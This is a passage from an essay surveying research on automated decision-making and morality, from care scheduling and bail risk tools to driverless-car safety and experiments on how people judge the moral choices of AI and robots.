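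Nguyen gives two reasons why people readily accept such numbers. People tend to believe what is easy to understand, and a number is easy to understand even for someone who knows nothing about the case. Numbers also offer some of the pleasure of a game, where the goal is clear and players know exactly how well they have done. Carers seldom get that pleasure from the job itself, because often no one can tell whether a morning's visits made anyone's life better.

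### Objections

Efficiency is itself a moral value when resources are scarce. If 40 people have been waiting for care without any visits, the 40 extra visits mean that all of them get washed and fed, and this benefit should be considered alongside the widow's lost conversation. Danaher makes a similar point about tax. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, evasion takes money from valuable public services, and algorithms can find patterns in financial records that people would miss.

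This is a good argument for shorter visits, and critics of efficiency can accept it. A manager who weighs conversation against the waiting list and decides the waiting list matters more has made the decision on moral grounds, so efficiency hasn't displaced moral concerns. The critics claim that people stop making the comparison. If the waiting list disappeared, the budget stayed the same and the visits still lasted 26 minutes, that would support their claim.

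Disregard for persons also means equal treatment. Weber traced bureaucracy partly to a horror of privilege, and the coordinator, like the loan officer, could favour some people over others. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by limiting the discretion of officials who may be biased without knowing it. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that could rely on human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce them.

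Critics usually reply that equal minutes aren't equal care, since a client who needs ten minutes to get out of a chair gets less from a 26-minute visit than one who is already up. That is true, but it is an argument for a better rule, and a rule that allowed for slow clients might well be fairer than relying on the coordinator's memory. The objection shows that not everything that used to influence her decisions was a moral consideration. If software removes her favouritism along with her sympathy, critics have to say whether they object to losing the favouritism or the sympathy.

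Bureaucracies also did all this before computers, and the agency's manager could have imposed 26-minute visits without one. Weber mentions that people of his time angrily rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and puts out a verdict at the bottom. Nguyen draws on a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that schools standardised grades to make them more useful to administrators and employers.

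Critics should concede this, and the more careful ones do. Software may still leave less room for judgement than paper did. A person has to apply a paper rule, so a sympathetic carer could write "26 minutes" on the form after a 40-minute visit. She can't do that if her phone logs when she arrives and leaves. Weber also held that every bureaucratic act rested on reasons people could debate, either a rule that covered the case or a weighing of ends and means. Such debate is harder when software has learned its rules from data. But these are differences of degree. An agency with paper forms and a harsh target might displace moral concerns more than one with sophisticated software and no target, and in that case the remedy would be to change the target.

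Perhaps the manager merely chose a bad objective. She could tell the software to send each client the same carer every day, allow more time for slow clients, and never save time if a client might miss a tablet as a result. Supporters of machine ethics would recommend changes like these, and they would clearly improve the schedule.

Nguyen doubts that better metrics can solve the whole problem, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows the historian Theodore Porter's example of the hide, an old English unit defined as the amount of land needed to support an average family. Its size varied with the soil and the weather, so only people who knew the area could apply it. A distant office can work with acres, but ten acres of desert won't support a family. For the agency, the equivalent of a hide would be however long it takes to leave a particular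 client comfortable. A carer in the room can judge this, but a manager with 200 clients can't check it.

Designers may also lose part of a moral aim when they translate it into a form that a system can use. In *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Dick, Chun and Canute complain that work on AI ethics has turned complex ideas such as fairness and equality into mathematical constraints on predictions. If a care manager adds a monthly loneliness score from 1 to 5, carers may learn to ask about it when the client is cheerful, and the score could improve without any change in the client's life.

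This reply works better for some aims than for others. The agency can count missed tablets accurately, and it loses nothing important by treating them as a fixed limit. Nguyen himself thinks that clear shared targets are worth their drawbacks for goals such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions. He recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and leave others to small groups or individuals. The agency could let the software schedule the tasks but leave half an hour of each shift for the carer to use as she sees fit, without recording how. Each carer would then see nine clients instead of ten. The manager would have to justify this to the 20 people who lost their visits, so she would at least have to make the moral comparison openly.

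### How to tell whether displacement has happened

The idea of displacement can easily become one that no evidence could contradict. If visits get shorter, a follower of Ellul can say that efficiency has displaced moral concerns, and if the agency later lengthens them because clients complain, that kindness has become one more technique for keeping customers. The mechanism at the agency is more specific, so researchers could test whether it operated.

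Anyone making this case would first need to show that moral considerations used to settle some decisions. This requires records from before the software, or from a similar agency without it. Researchers could compare pairs of clients who had the same list of tasks but differed in some morally relevant way, such as a recent bereavement. If the coordinator never gave the bereaved clients more time, there was no such concern for the software to displace. If she did, and the difference disappeared after the software was introduced while the two groups' needs stayed the same, that would be the central evidence.

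Researchers would also have to ask staff what they value and why they decide as they do. If staff had concluded after discussion that long conversations were unfair to people on the waiting list, their moral beliefs would have changed through argument, and "displacement" would be the wrong word. The word would fit much better if staff still said that bereaved clients should get more time but hadn't noticed that nobody gave it to them. Nguyen's distinction suggests also checking whether anyone still corrects the proxy. Suppose the agency learned that clients with shorter visits were eating less. A manager who was using minutes as a controlled proxy would reconsider the target, while one whose values the target had captured would probably look for a breakfast that took less time.

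Finding the cause is harder, because agencies often buy scheduling software when their budgets shrink, and a smaller budget would shorten visits anyway. An agency with many branches could separate the possible causes by keeping branch budgets equal and giving some branches only the software, some only the target, some both and some neither. If visits to bereaved clients got shorter wherever there was a target, with or without the software, automation would account for little of the effect.

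Moral deskilling has to be tested separately, since staff who no longer use their judgement may still have it. Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* proposes combining philosophical analysis with social psychology experiments, on the grounds that the technologies are too new and powerful to wait for a long-term study. At the agency, researchers could switch the software off for a fortnight and ask the coordinators to plan the visits themselves. If the coordinators soon gave more time to the clients who needed it, they had lost only the freedom to use their judgement. If they planned badly, researchers would still have to compare them with equally experienced coordinators at an agency that had never automated, because planning 200 visits by hand is difficult for anyone.

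## The case that automation raises moral standards

Defenders of automation start by measuring how people decide without machines, and they regard the results as a moral problem in themselves. People treat similar cases differently for no good reason, act on prejudices they don't notice, and leave little record for anyone to inspect. Defenders therefore question whether human moral judgement was good enough to be worth keeping, as people who fear moral deskilling assume.

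### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem. They distinguish it from bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average. A bank's lending decisions are biased if every loan officer is too hard on applicants from one district, and noisy if one officer would approve an application that another would refuse.

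Nobody can see noise in a single case, because only one officer decides it. To find it, an organisation has to run a noise audit, in which several people judge the same files separately. Two of the book's authors ran one at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. With a 55% difference, one underwriter might ask for £7,250 and another for £12,750. Asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10%.

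Unlike an insurance customer, who can switch companies, a defendant can't choose another judge. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. If two people get such different sentences for the same crime, at least one of them has grounds for complaint, whatever the right sentence is.

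If error is measured as the average squared distance from the right answer, it equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose a bank's officers overestimate each applicant's chance of default by 5 percentage points on average, and their estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their total error is 5² + 15², or 250. A formula that always gives the same answer to the same file has no noise, so even if it has twice the officers' bias and overestimates every applicant's risk by 10 points, its total error is only 100.

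The calculation treats bias and noise as equally bad, which people may reasonably dispute. If the formula's error falls on one group, it will count against members of that group every time, whereas ten noisy officers would sometimes have judged them more favorably. Some software is noisy too. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a bank that used one to judge applicants would also need a noise audit.

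A fixed lending formula is easier to check for prejudice than a loan officer is. An auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's district, and compare the scores. A loan officer would probably notice the duplicate, and if asked to explain his decision, he might sincerely give reasons that had played no part in it. But an auditor can test the formula this way only if the bank allows it.

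### Bail decisions in New York

Even if people decide badly, software might not decide better. Bail decisions are useful for comparing the two because judges make many of them and they depend largely on a prediction. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. When Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied these decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

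Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They used part of the data to train software to predict the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, based on age, criminal record and current charge, but not race. They then tested the software on other cases. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the software placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

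It's harder to tell whether judges jailed the wrong people, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. Jailed defendants may therefore have been riskier than released defendants with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 much like them. The researchers have the software pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 released in each group. Because all of these people were actually released, the researchers can tell from the records who came back to court. If 12 of the strict judge's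 80 failed to appear but only 9 of the software's 80 did, the software chose better. This comparison tests only the software's choice of additional defendants to jail. To simulate an entirely new policy, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, and then check how much the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than they looked.

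In the simulation, the software could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer with no increase in crime. The study uses "crime" to mean whatever outcome the software predicts, which in the main results is failure to appear in court. But every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the software could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. If the jailing figure is even roughly right, New York was jailing many people it could have released without making anyone less safe.

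The main criticism is that judges may be pursuing aims other than the one the software predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated that judges might care especially about violence or racial inequality, and their results on those outcomes address this well. But the results don't account for a judge who releases a risky teenager believing that jail would ruin the boy, or a mother because nobody else can look after her children. Such a judge looks bad at predicting risk, though he may have predicted it accurately and thought something else mattered more.

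The economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate the two explanations by looking for decisions that a judge's aims and private information could not plausibly account for. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Some of the problem is therefore real error, though the estimate depends on which of a defendant's characteristics one thinks a judge may legitimately care about.

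### When judges receive the scores

The New York simulation replaced judges with software, but courts have mostly given judges a score and let them decide. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia judges began to receive risk scores before sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but the study detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

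Judges were consistently more lenient with young defendants than the recommendations called for. Young people reoffend more, so their age raised their scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because people consider the young less responsible for what they do. Youth was therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the aim was to prevent crime, but a shorter one if the aim was to punish people as they deserved. This strongly supports the criticism of the New York study, because some of what looked like poor prediction was a moral judgement.

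*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether recommendations from a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. The tool combines nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and the judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half or so of the cases. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of all cases, while the judge required it in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% after seeing it, but made mistakes just as often. Following the tool in every case would have led to more mistakes, especially by requiring bail from people who would not have offended.

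This measure counts an unnecessary bail and a missed offence as equally serious. Someone who thought a violent crime was ten times worse than an unnecessary bail might rate the tool more highly. The tool is also much simpler than the software in the New York study, so the trial doesn't refute the simulation.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of prediction, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.7 means that when one defendant reoffends and another doesn't, the tool rates the reoffender as the higher risk 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

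Advice can still have a large effect when a judge is undecided. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. She thinks the recommendations may have protected judges from blame. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone hears about a harmless defendant who is jailed. In these cases, the recommendations seem to have influenced judges by making leniency less risky for them, as well as by informing them.

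### A machine as moral adviser

Some philosophers want software to help people live up to their own principles. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed such a "moral artificial intelligence" in 2015, and Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from ordinary failures, like that of a shopper who cares about animals but doesn't have time to find out which eggs are really free-range, or of people who sincerely believe in equality but whose racist intuitions still distort their judgements.

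A user tells such an adviser which moral criteria matter to her. If she can't say, the software asks what she would consider right in various situations and works out rules from her answers. It then gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they meet her criteria, but she makes the choice herself. For example, someone who cares about animal welfare and fair pay could ask where to have dinner and get a list of restaurants ranked by both standards.

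Software could also help people apply their own principles more consistently at work. Suppose a loan officer tells a software adviser that everyone deserves a chance to explain a missed payment. The software checks his files and finds that he asked for an explanation from nine of the last ten homeowners he refused, but from only three of the last ten tenants. He may not have known this, and he can correct it without changing his principles.

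Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can consider all of them at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. Their proposal is less ambitious because the adviser only gives advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", which they think respects the user's autonomy.

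One objection is that such an adviser would reinforce its user's existing values. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the basic design would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint, so they would have experts build in limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. These limits might stop the psychopath, but they wouldn't stop a landlord from acting on his belief that tenants on benefits are lazy. Without the adviser, he may sometimes like one of them and let her a flat. An adviser that held him to his principle would reduce noise, but it would also make him more unjust, because he would apply his bias every time.

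Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice can lead people to reconsider their principles. They imagine a man who wants to do as much good as possible and whose adviser tells him to give away half his income. He might settle on a third, or decide that his moral theory asks too much. He may well end up more generous, but he has also changed the principle that made him uncomfortable, and the landlord could do the same with any advice he disliked. How people respond to moral advice from machines is a question for experiments. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that instead questions its user's reasons, as Socrates did. This seems a better protection against flattery, since a landlord who had to explain why he thought his tenants lazy might find he had no evidence.

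### When driving becomes wrong

A personal adviser leaves its user's moral standards largely up to her. Driverless cars could raise the standard that everyone has to meet. Robert Sparrow, who argued that killing people with autonomous weapons is disrespectful, takes a very different view of machines on the road. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it would be unethical to sell driverless cars that are no safer than human drivers, but that once the cars reduce the risk to other people, it will be unethical for humans to drive. The argument can be put like this:

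1. It is wrong to expose other people to a serious risk that one could easily avoid.
2. Drunk driving is wrong for this reason, even on a night when the driver hits nobody.
3. Once driverless cars are safer for other people than sober human drivers are, anyone who drives exposes others to a risk she could avoid by letting the car drive.
4. Driving will therefore be wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is.

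Automation can raise moral standards without anyone adopting a new moral principle. People already believe that drivers should take reasonable care, and machines that drive more safely than people would raise the standard for what counts as reasonable. A social norm against driving could follow if most people stopped driving and came to expect the same of others. People might then disapprove of a parent who drove her children to school as they now disapprove of a drunk driver.

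The argument is weakest in its use of the word "easily". Trains and buses are already much safer than cars in many places, but few people think it wrong to drive when there is a bus. They usually consider the extra time and trouble a good enough excuse. Someone who can't afford a driverless car, or lives where none operate, has a similar excuse. The size of the safety difference matters too, since a 1% reduction in risk would hardly make driving yourself comparable to drunk driving.

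The evidence suggests a much larger reduction, at least for one company. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with no human driver to those of human drivers in the same cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than for human drivers. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, which matters most for Sparrow and Howard's argument because pedestrians haven't agreed to share the risk of the ride.

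Newer cars, rather than better driving, explain very little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The taxis had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features.

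These studies still can't show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.6 to 0.8 fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, and about half the time they would have none. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, but human drivers would have only two or three fatal crashes over that distance. National rates also include fast rural roads, while the taxis in the study drove mostly on city streets.

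The results come from a few warm cities and from one company, whose own staff did the crash study, so they provide little evidence about snow, country roads or other companies' cars. The human benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver is safer than that average, and the argument applies to her only if the taxi is safer than she is. The taxi may well be safer, given reductions of around 90%, but a comparison with average drivers can't prove that.

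### Which aim to improve

The software in the New York study could reduce crime, reduce jailing, or do some of each, depending on how many people the city was willing to jail. That number is a moral choice, like the bank's cut-off for loans, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk thresholds. Better prediction also doesn't determine which of several conflicting definitions of fairness a court should adopt.

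New York later decided that risk was the wrong thing to consider for many defendants. Under a reform that took effect in January 2020, most people arrested for nonviolent offences could go home without paying bail, whatever their predicted risk, though legislators have since narrowed the reform. Yale Scientific quotes Julia Dressel, who has studied risk scores, as saying that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. If she is right, jailing people before trial is wrong however accurately the city chooses them, and even a perfectly accurate tool would only make the practice more efficient.

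Defenders of automation can reply that judges already pursued aims without having to state them, but a city that installs software has to write down how much risk it will accept. Like other written norms, that limit helps only if the city publishes it and voters have some power to change it.

Sparrow and Howard care about safety, but they also argue that driverless technology could help establish a universal and efficient public transport system. A city full of private driverless cars might have very few crashes and still leave poorer residents without good public transport.

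## Do people apply different moral norms to machines?

Sparrow and Howard expect people to start blaming drivers who could have let the car drive. But people also judge the cars. If they apply different norms to machines than to each other, then handing a decision to a machine changes which norms apply, even if nobody has changed their mind about right and wrong. Supporters of machine ethics would then have to decide whether to build in the norms people follow or the norms people expect machines to follow. Critics who want people to keep making some decisions might also cite public dislike of machine decisions.

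### Early experiments on blame and aversion

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's moral judgements about humans and robots. In two online experiments, 316 participants in total judged either a person or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save many. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice too, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. If a railway automated such a choice, the public might therefore expect the machine to make the sacrifice, and blame it more than they would blame a signalman if it did nothing.

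People may also excuse humans and machines differently. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) used a dilemma about a lethal military strike and found that people see artificial agents less readily than humans as part of a social structure. A pilot can say that his commanders approved the strike, but the same excuse may sound odd when offered for a drone's software.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced part of this aversion to a belief that morality requires a full human mind, one that can both think and feel. Participants minded less if the machine only gave advice, but the aversion was hard to remove.

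In 2021, Hidalgo and colleagues published *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments in which some Americans read that a person had done something and others read that a machine had done the same thing. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Bigman and colleagues later found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced.

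These two findings are consistent if outrage is mainly a response to bad motives. Suppose a bank has been refusing loans to applicants from one district for years. Customers may think the outcome is equally harmful either way, but be angrier if a loan officer made the decisions than if software did. A bank that expects less anger over its software than over its staff has less reason to check the software for discrimination.

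### Paying people to report a norm

Most of these experiments asked participants for their own opinions, which can badly misrepresent a norm, as the survey of Oregon landlords showed. In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method of paying people to report the norm itself. Participants read about an action and rate it on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They can't consult one another, and they earn a bonus if their rating matches the one other participants gave most often.

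Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with keeping all of a £10 windfall, but believes that most people would call it very inappropriate. An ordinary survey would record her own opinion. Here she is more likely to earn the bonus if she gives the answer she expects from everyone else. If most participants expect the same answer, they share a belief about what other people approve of, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. The bonus also discourages them from choosing an answer merely to look good.

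The method can also record a shared mistake. If most people had no objection to machines but thought that others did, they would give machines low ratings and collect their bonuses. This is a drawback for studying what people privately think. But the mistaken belief can still affect how people behave, so it may be the right thing to measure for predicting behaviour.

### When a language model divides the money

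*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) applied the method to language models that act for people. In September 2025, a representative British sample of 1,153 people rated choices in the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 with another who has no say. About half read that a person made the choice, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Each participant rated all eleven splits in whole pounds and could earn a 50p bonus.

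Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, so the norm about what to do was the same for the model and the person. But participants gave the model lower ratings than the person for eight of the eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving £7. Niszczota and Antoniou converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, with neighbouring answers two-thirds of a point apart. Giving away £4 scored 0.21 lower when a model did it, equivalent to about three in ten participants choosing the next answer down.

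An equal split also scored 0.20 lower when it came from a model. A stricter standard of fairness can't easily explain this, because an equal split is as fair as the game allows. Participants may instead have expected others to object to the delegation itself. That objection seems to fade when the model gives £8 or more, since the ratings for those amounts did not clearly differ.

In October 2025, a representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate moves were in the Ultimatum Game, in which the second player can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. People often reject low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference in how participants rated rejections by a person and by an AI model acting for someone. People seem fairly willing to let a machine enforce a norm of fairness, although the study was designed to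 detect only differences above a certain size.

The result was different when the model made the offers. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 if it came from a model than if it came from a person, but this was not true of low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such generous offers seem unfair to the person the model works for, who would keep only 2 if it offered 8. They conclude that people expect such a model to be neither mean nor too generous.

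This may be a norm for anyone who handles someone else's money, rather than for machines in particular. People would probably also object if a solicitor gave away most of a client's settlement. Niszczota and Antoniou compared a person who decides for herself with a model that decides for her, but they didn't include a group in which she delegated to another person, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the machine and how much from the delegation.

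### The cost of an AI label

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested whether people treat machines differently when their own money is at stake, which ratings of appropriateness don't show. The experiment put 2,234 Americans in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label, so the label was the only thing the experimenters varied about a player.

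In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 73p a round and those labelled Human about 88p. Players who faced one opponent of each kind made the AI a lower opening offer. Those labelled Human, for example, offered 3.3 points on average to the Human opponent and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. They earned less even when all three players accepted the deal.

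The gap was 16p when the instructions described the AI as an independent agent and 15p when they described it as a delegate making decisions for a person. If participants had simply thought that a machine has no use for money, the gap should have narrowed more for the delegate, though the data can't rule out a modest effect of the description. Participants may also have guessed that a machine would settle for less, in which case the gap would reflect bargaining tactics rather than a moral norm. Either way, a person who sends a machine to negotiate might get worse terms.

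Godazgar and colleagues also cite studies in which the label mattered less or not at all. In one, Wang and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared when language models acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This resembles the British and American ratings, in which people disapproved of models that gave too little or too much.

### Checking a rule and making one

People may accept a machine more readily if someone else has already settled the moral question. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish moral decision-making, which is working out what is right, from moral compliance, which is upholding rules that others have chosen. A company makes a moral decision when it decides how to treat its suppliers' workers, while an inspector who checks factories against an agreed ban on forced labour is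 upholding compliance.

In one study, 259 participants read about a shoe company that had put either an AI system or an executive in charge of checking that its manufacturing was ethical. They were more willing to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found similar differences for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students. The gap was larger in a study with 299 participants about a bank (5.24 versus 4.21 on a combined measure of how appropriate people found the arrangement and whether they would bank there). These participants were also less suspicious of the AI's motives.

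The human checkers in these studies worked for firms that rewarded executives for profits, so they could gain from overlooking abuses. An independent inspector might have done as well as the AI. Participants also seem to have given little weight to the fact that the same firm chose the AI and could profit from a lenient one.

Nyilasy and colleagues tried to test whether suspicion of motives explained the preference. In a study with another 601 participants, they told some that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethical rules. If the explanation was right, this should have removed the AI's advantage. Willingness to buy fell sharply with both checkers, but the AI's lead stayed at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the test was inconclusive.

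Only the last study compared the two roles directly. In it, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 34 when the job was to define acceptable labour practices and 47 when it was to enforce rules the company had already adopted. People therefore objected less to an AI that enforced rules, but unlike participants in the earlier studies, they still did not prefer it to a human. The different format may explain this, because earlier participants read about only one checker and did not have to choose between an AI and a human.

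When asked for their reasons, 52% of those who read about the decision-making role mentioned something special about moral decisions, such as emotion or complexity, compared with 33% for the compliance role. They mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives in 18% of answers about decision-making and 35% of answers about compliance. So whether people see a machine's lack of human feelings and desires as a flaw or a strength seems to depend on its role.

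### Moral opinions from an unknown author

Language models also write about morality without deciding anything. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) adapted the moral Turing test that Allen and colleagues had discussed. They showed a representative sample of American adults ten pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4, explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. They first let participants assume that people had written all the passages, and asked which author seemed, for example, more virtuous.

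Participants rated GPT-4's answers above the human ones on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, before they learned that a computer had written some of the passages. Once told, they could often tell which, possibly because those passages seemed better. The human answers came from university undergraduates, so the comparison was not very demanding. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the way GPT-4 writes. Whatever the explanation, people who don't know the source show no sign of holding a machine's moral opinions to a harsher standard.

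People appear to agree less with a justification when they suspect that AI wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, a study with a co-author at Google DeepMind, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guess whether a person or a language model had written each, and say whether they agreed with it. Participants guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They showed no overall preference for human justifications, and favoured the models' in particularly difficult moral scenarios. But they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whether or not AI had written them. An earlier version of the research, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), which used models from the GPT-3.5 family, reported the same bias among 230 participants.

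This could be prejudice against machines, or participants may guess that a machine wrote an argument because they dislike it. Garcia and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, perhaps because they expected AI to reason that way. To find out which came first, the dislike or the guess, researchers would have to assign the labels at random, as the bargaining experiment did. That experiment makes a real bias against AI more plausible, though it concerned money rather than moral arguments.

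People can expect a machine to weigh costs and benefits without finding its calculations persuasive. This may explain why some participants disagreed with cost-benefit reasoning while others blamed a robot for not sacrificing one person to save many, findings that otherwise seem hard to reconcile. An engineer who wanted a machine to follow the norms people hold for machines would have to choose between making it act as people expect and having it give reasons they accept.

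### What the differences depend on

The experiments suggest that people hold machines to much the same standards of right action as humans, at least in simple cases, but differ over when a machine should act instead of a person. British participants thought half the money was the right share whether a person or a machine divided it. The main exception is the sacrificial dilemma, where people expected a robot to act differently from a human.

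People object least to machines that uphold a rule, whether by rejecting an offer on someone's behalf or by inspecting a factory. Yet a machine that followed the clearest rule in the Dictator Game, splitting the money equally, still got lower ratings than a person. Both results would make sense if people judge the motives of whoever brought the machine in. Someone who lets a model divide a windfall may seem to be avoiding an awkward choice, while a company that uses software to replace an executive who has a conflict of interest seems to be limiting its own discretion. Researchers could test this by comparing ratings of a model the player chose to use with ratings of one the experimenter imposed. If only the chosen model got lower ratings, the objection would be to the player's motives.

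The stakes probably matter too, but none of this work shows how much. Bigman and Gray asked about medicine and war, while the games involved a few pounds, and the studies differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. The evidence on advice is somewhat better. People prefer machines to advise rather than decide, and they may even rate a machine's advice above a human's if they don't know where it came from. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people could uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from AI.

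This suggests that the bank's customers would object less to software that checks whether officers followed the lending rules than to software that decides what counts as a good excuse for a missed payment, even if the bank used the same program for both.

### Judging a machine on paper

Most of these findings come from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants judge from home. Researchers can change one word, from "executive" to "AI", and keep everything else the same to isolate the effect of that word, but participants have to imagine the machine. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which robot am I thinking about?*, found that people who read about a "robot" in a moral dilemma appear to picture a mechanical one, and that a robot's appearance affects how they judge it. Someone who reads "AI system" in 2026 may picture a chatbot, so two studies that use similar words may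 be about quite different machines.

Participants who read a vignette also learn things they would rarely know in real life, such as who made the decision, what the alternatives were and sometimes what the decision-maker stood to gain. The letter sent to the woman who wanted a loan for her van may mention none of this, so she may never judge the software. Willingness to buy imaginary shoes is also weak evidence of what people do in a shop. Like the Moral Machine, a vignette can force participants to make a choice they would rather refuse to make.

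The economic games deal with some of these problems by paying participants for real choices or accurate guesses, but they are far simpler than decisions in a hospital or a benefit office. All participants in the norm-elicitation and bargaining studies were British or American, and Godazgar and colleagues note that responses to artificial agents vary across countries.

### Whether familiarity changes the judgement

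The bargaining experiment found little evidence that the gap between the labels changed over ten rounds, as it might if aversion faded when people got used to machines. But the ten rounds lasted at most 20 minutes, and the players behind the AI labels were people, so participants could not learn how a real machine behaves. Godazgar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which people who could choose their partners learned to prefer trustworthy AI over humans. Experience of a reliable machine may therefore reduce aversion more than mere exposure does.

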